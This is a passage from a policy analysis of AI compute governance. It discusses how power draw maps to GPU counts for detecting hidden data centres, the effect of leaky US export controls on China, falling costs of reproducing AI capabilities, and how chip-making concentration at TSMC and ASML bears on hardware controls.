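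The conversion from power to computing seems sound for recent chips. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* estimates that 10 gigawatts would support 3.7 million of Nvidia's GB200-generation GPUs, with a combined speed of 2 × 10²² operations a second. Ten megawatts would therefore support 3,700 GPUs, which would match about 10,000 H100s at 8-bit precision. If later chips do twice as much work per watt, a 5-megawatt site will provide the same computing power, and satellites might miss it.

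The more optimistic parts of the argument also depend on a large assumption, that states have agreed to put all their AI chips in monitored buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only whether control is technically feasible, not the legal, commercial and political obstacles, and they don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. If new production were under control, governments would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. But a state with its own factories outside the agreement could keep adding to its hidden stock.

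### What partial coverage achieves

A rule with gaps can still make avoidance slow and expensive. If controls leave a developer with a tenth of the chips it wants, a run that would have taken one month takes ten. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for the same result by two-thirds each year, the developer would have to wait about two years before it could do the work in a month.

China's experience suggests that leaky export controls still have an effect. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) attributes China's constraints largely to US export controls, despite smuggling. But it also describes Chinese companies adapting by spreading cheap, openly available models that are nearly as advanced as the best. The controls seem to have done more to limit how much computing China can do than to keep it from building capable models.

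The effect also fades. In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, Sytsma (2026) models how the cost of reproducing an AI capability falls once it has been demonstrated, so that more actors find it worth acquiring. If only a rich state can afford to use a gap in coverage today, a company may be able to afford it a few years later. A two-year delay could be valuable if governments used it to prepare defences, but it wouldn't keep the capability rare for long.

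### The few companies that make the chips

Control over new chips depends on only a few companies being able to make them. TSMC made more than 90% of the world's advanced chips as of 2023, according to CSIS, and it also dominates the packaging that joins an accelerator to its memory. Governments have only a handful of companies to supervise, namely TSMC, ASML and the three memory makers.

Huawei's alleged purchases from TSMC are a warning against relying too much on factories to install governance mechanisms. If the allegation is true, the most important factories in the industry supplied more than 2 million chips to a buyer that export controls were meant to exclude. A factory can install a mechanism in every chip it makes for known customers and still make chips for a front company whose design has none. Governments would have to check the designs and the customers as well as count the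 chips.

Ansari argues that the period in which this concentration makes hardware governance practical is shrinking, and may last about as long as the five and a half to eight years the mechanisms take to develop and spread. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the supply chain to stay concentrated in the coming years, and think a secret factory couldn't make frontier AI chips today. However, a state outside the agreement doesn't need to keep its factories secret, and other governments could watch one being built without gaining any control over what its chips contain.
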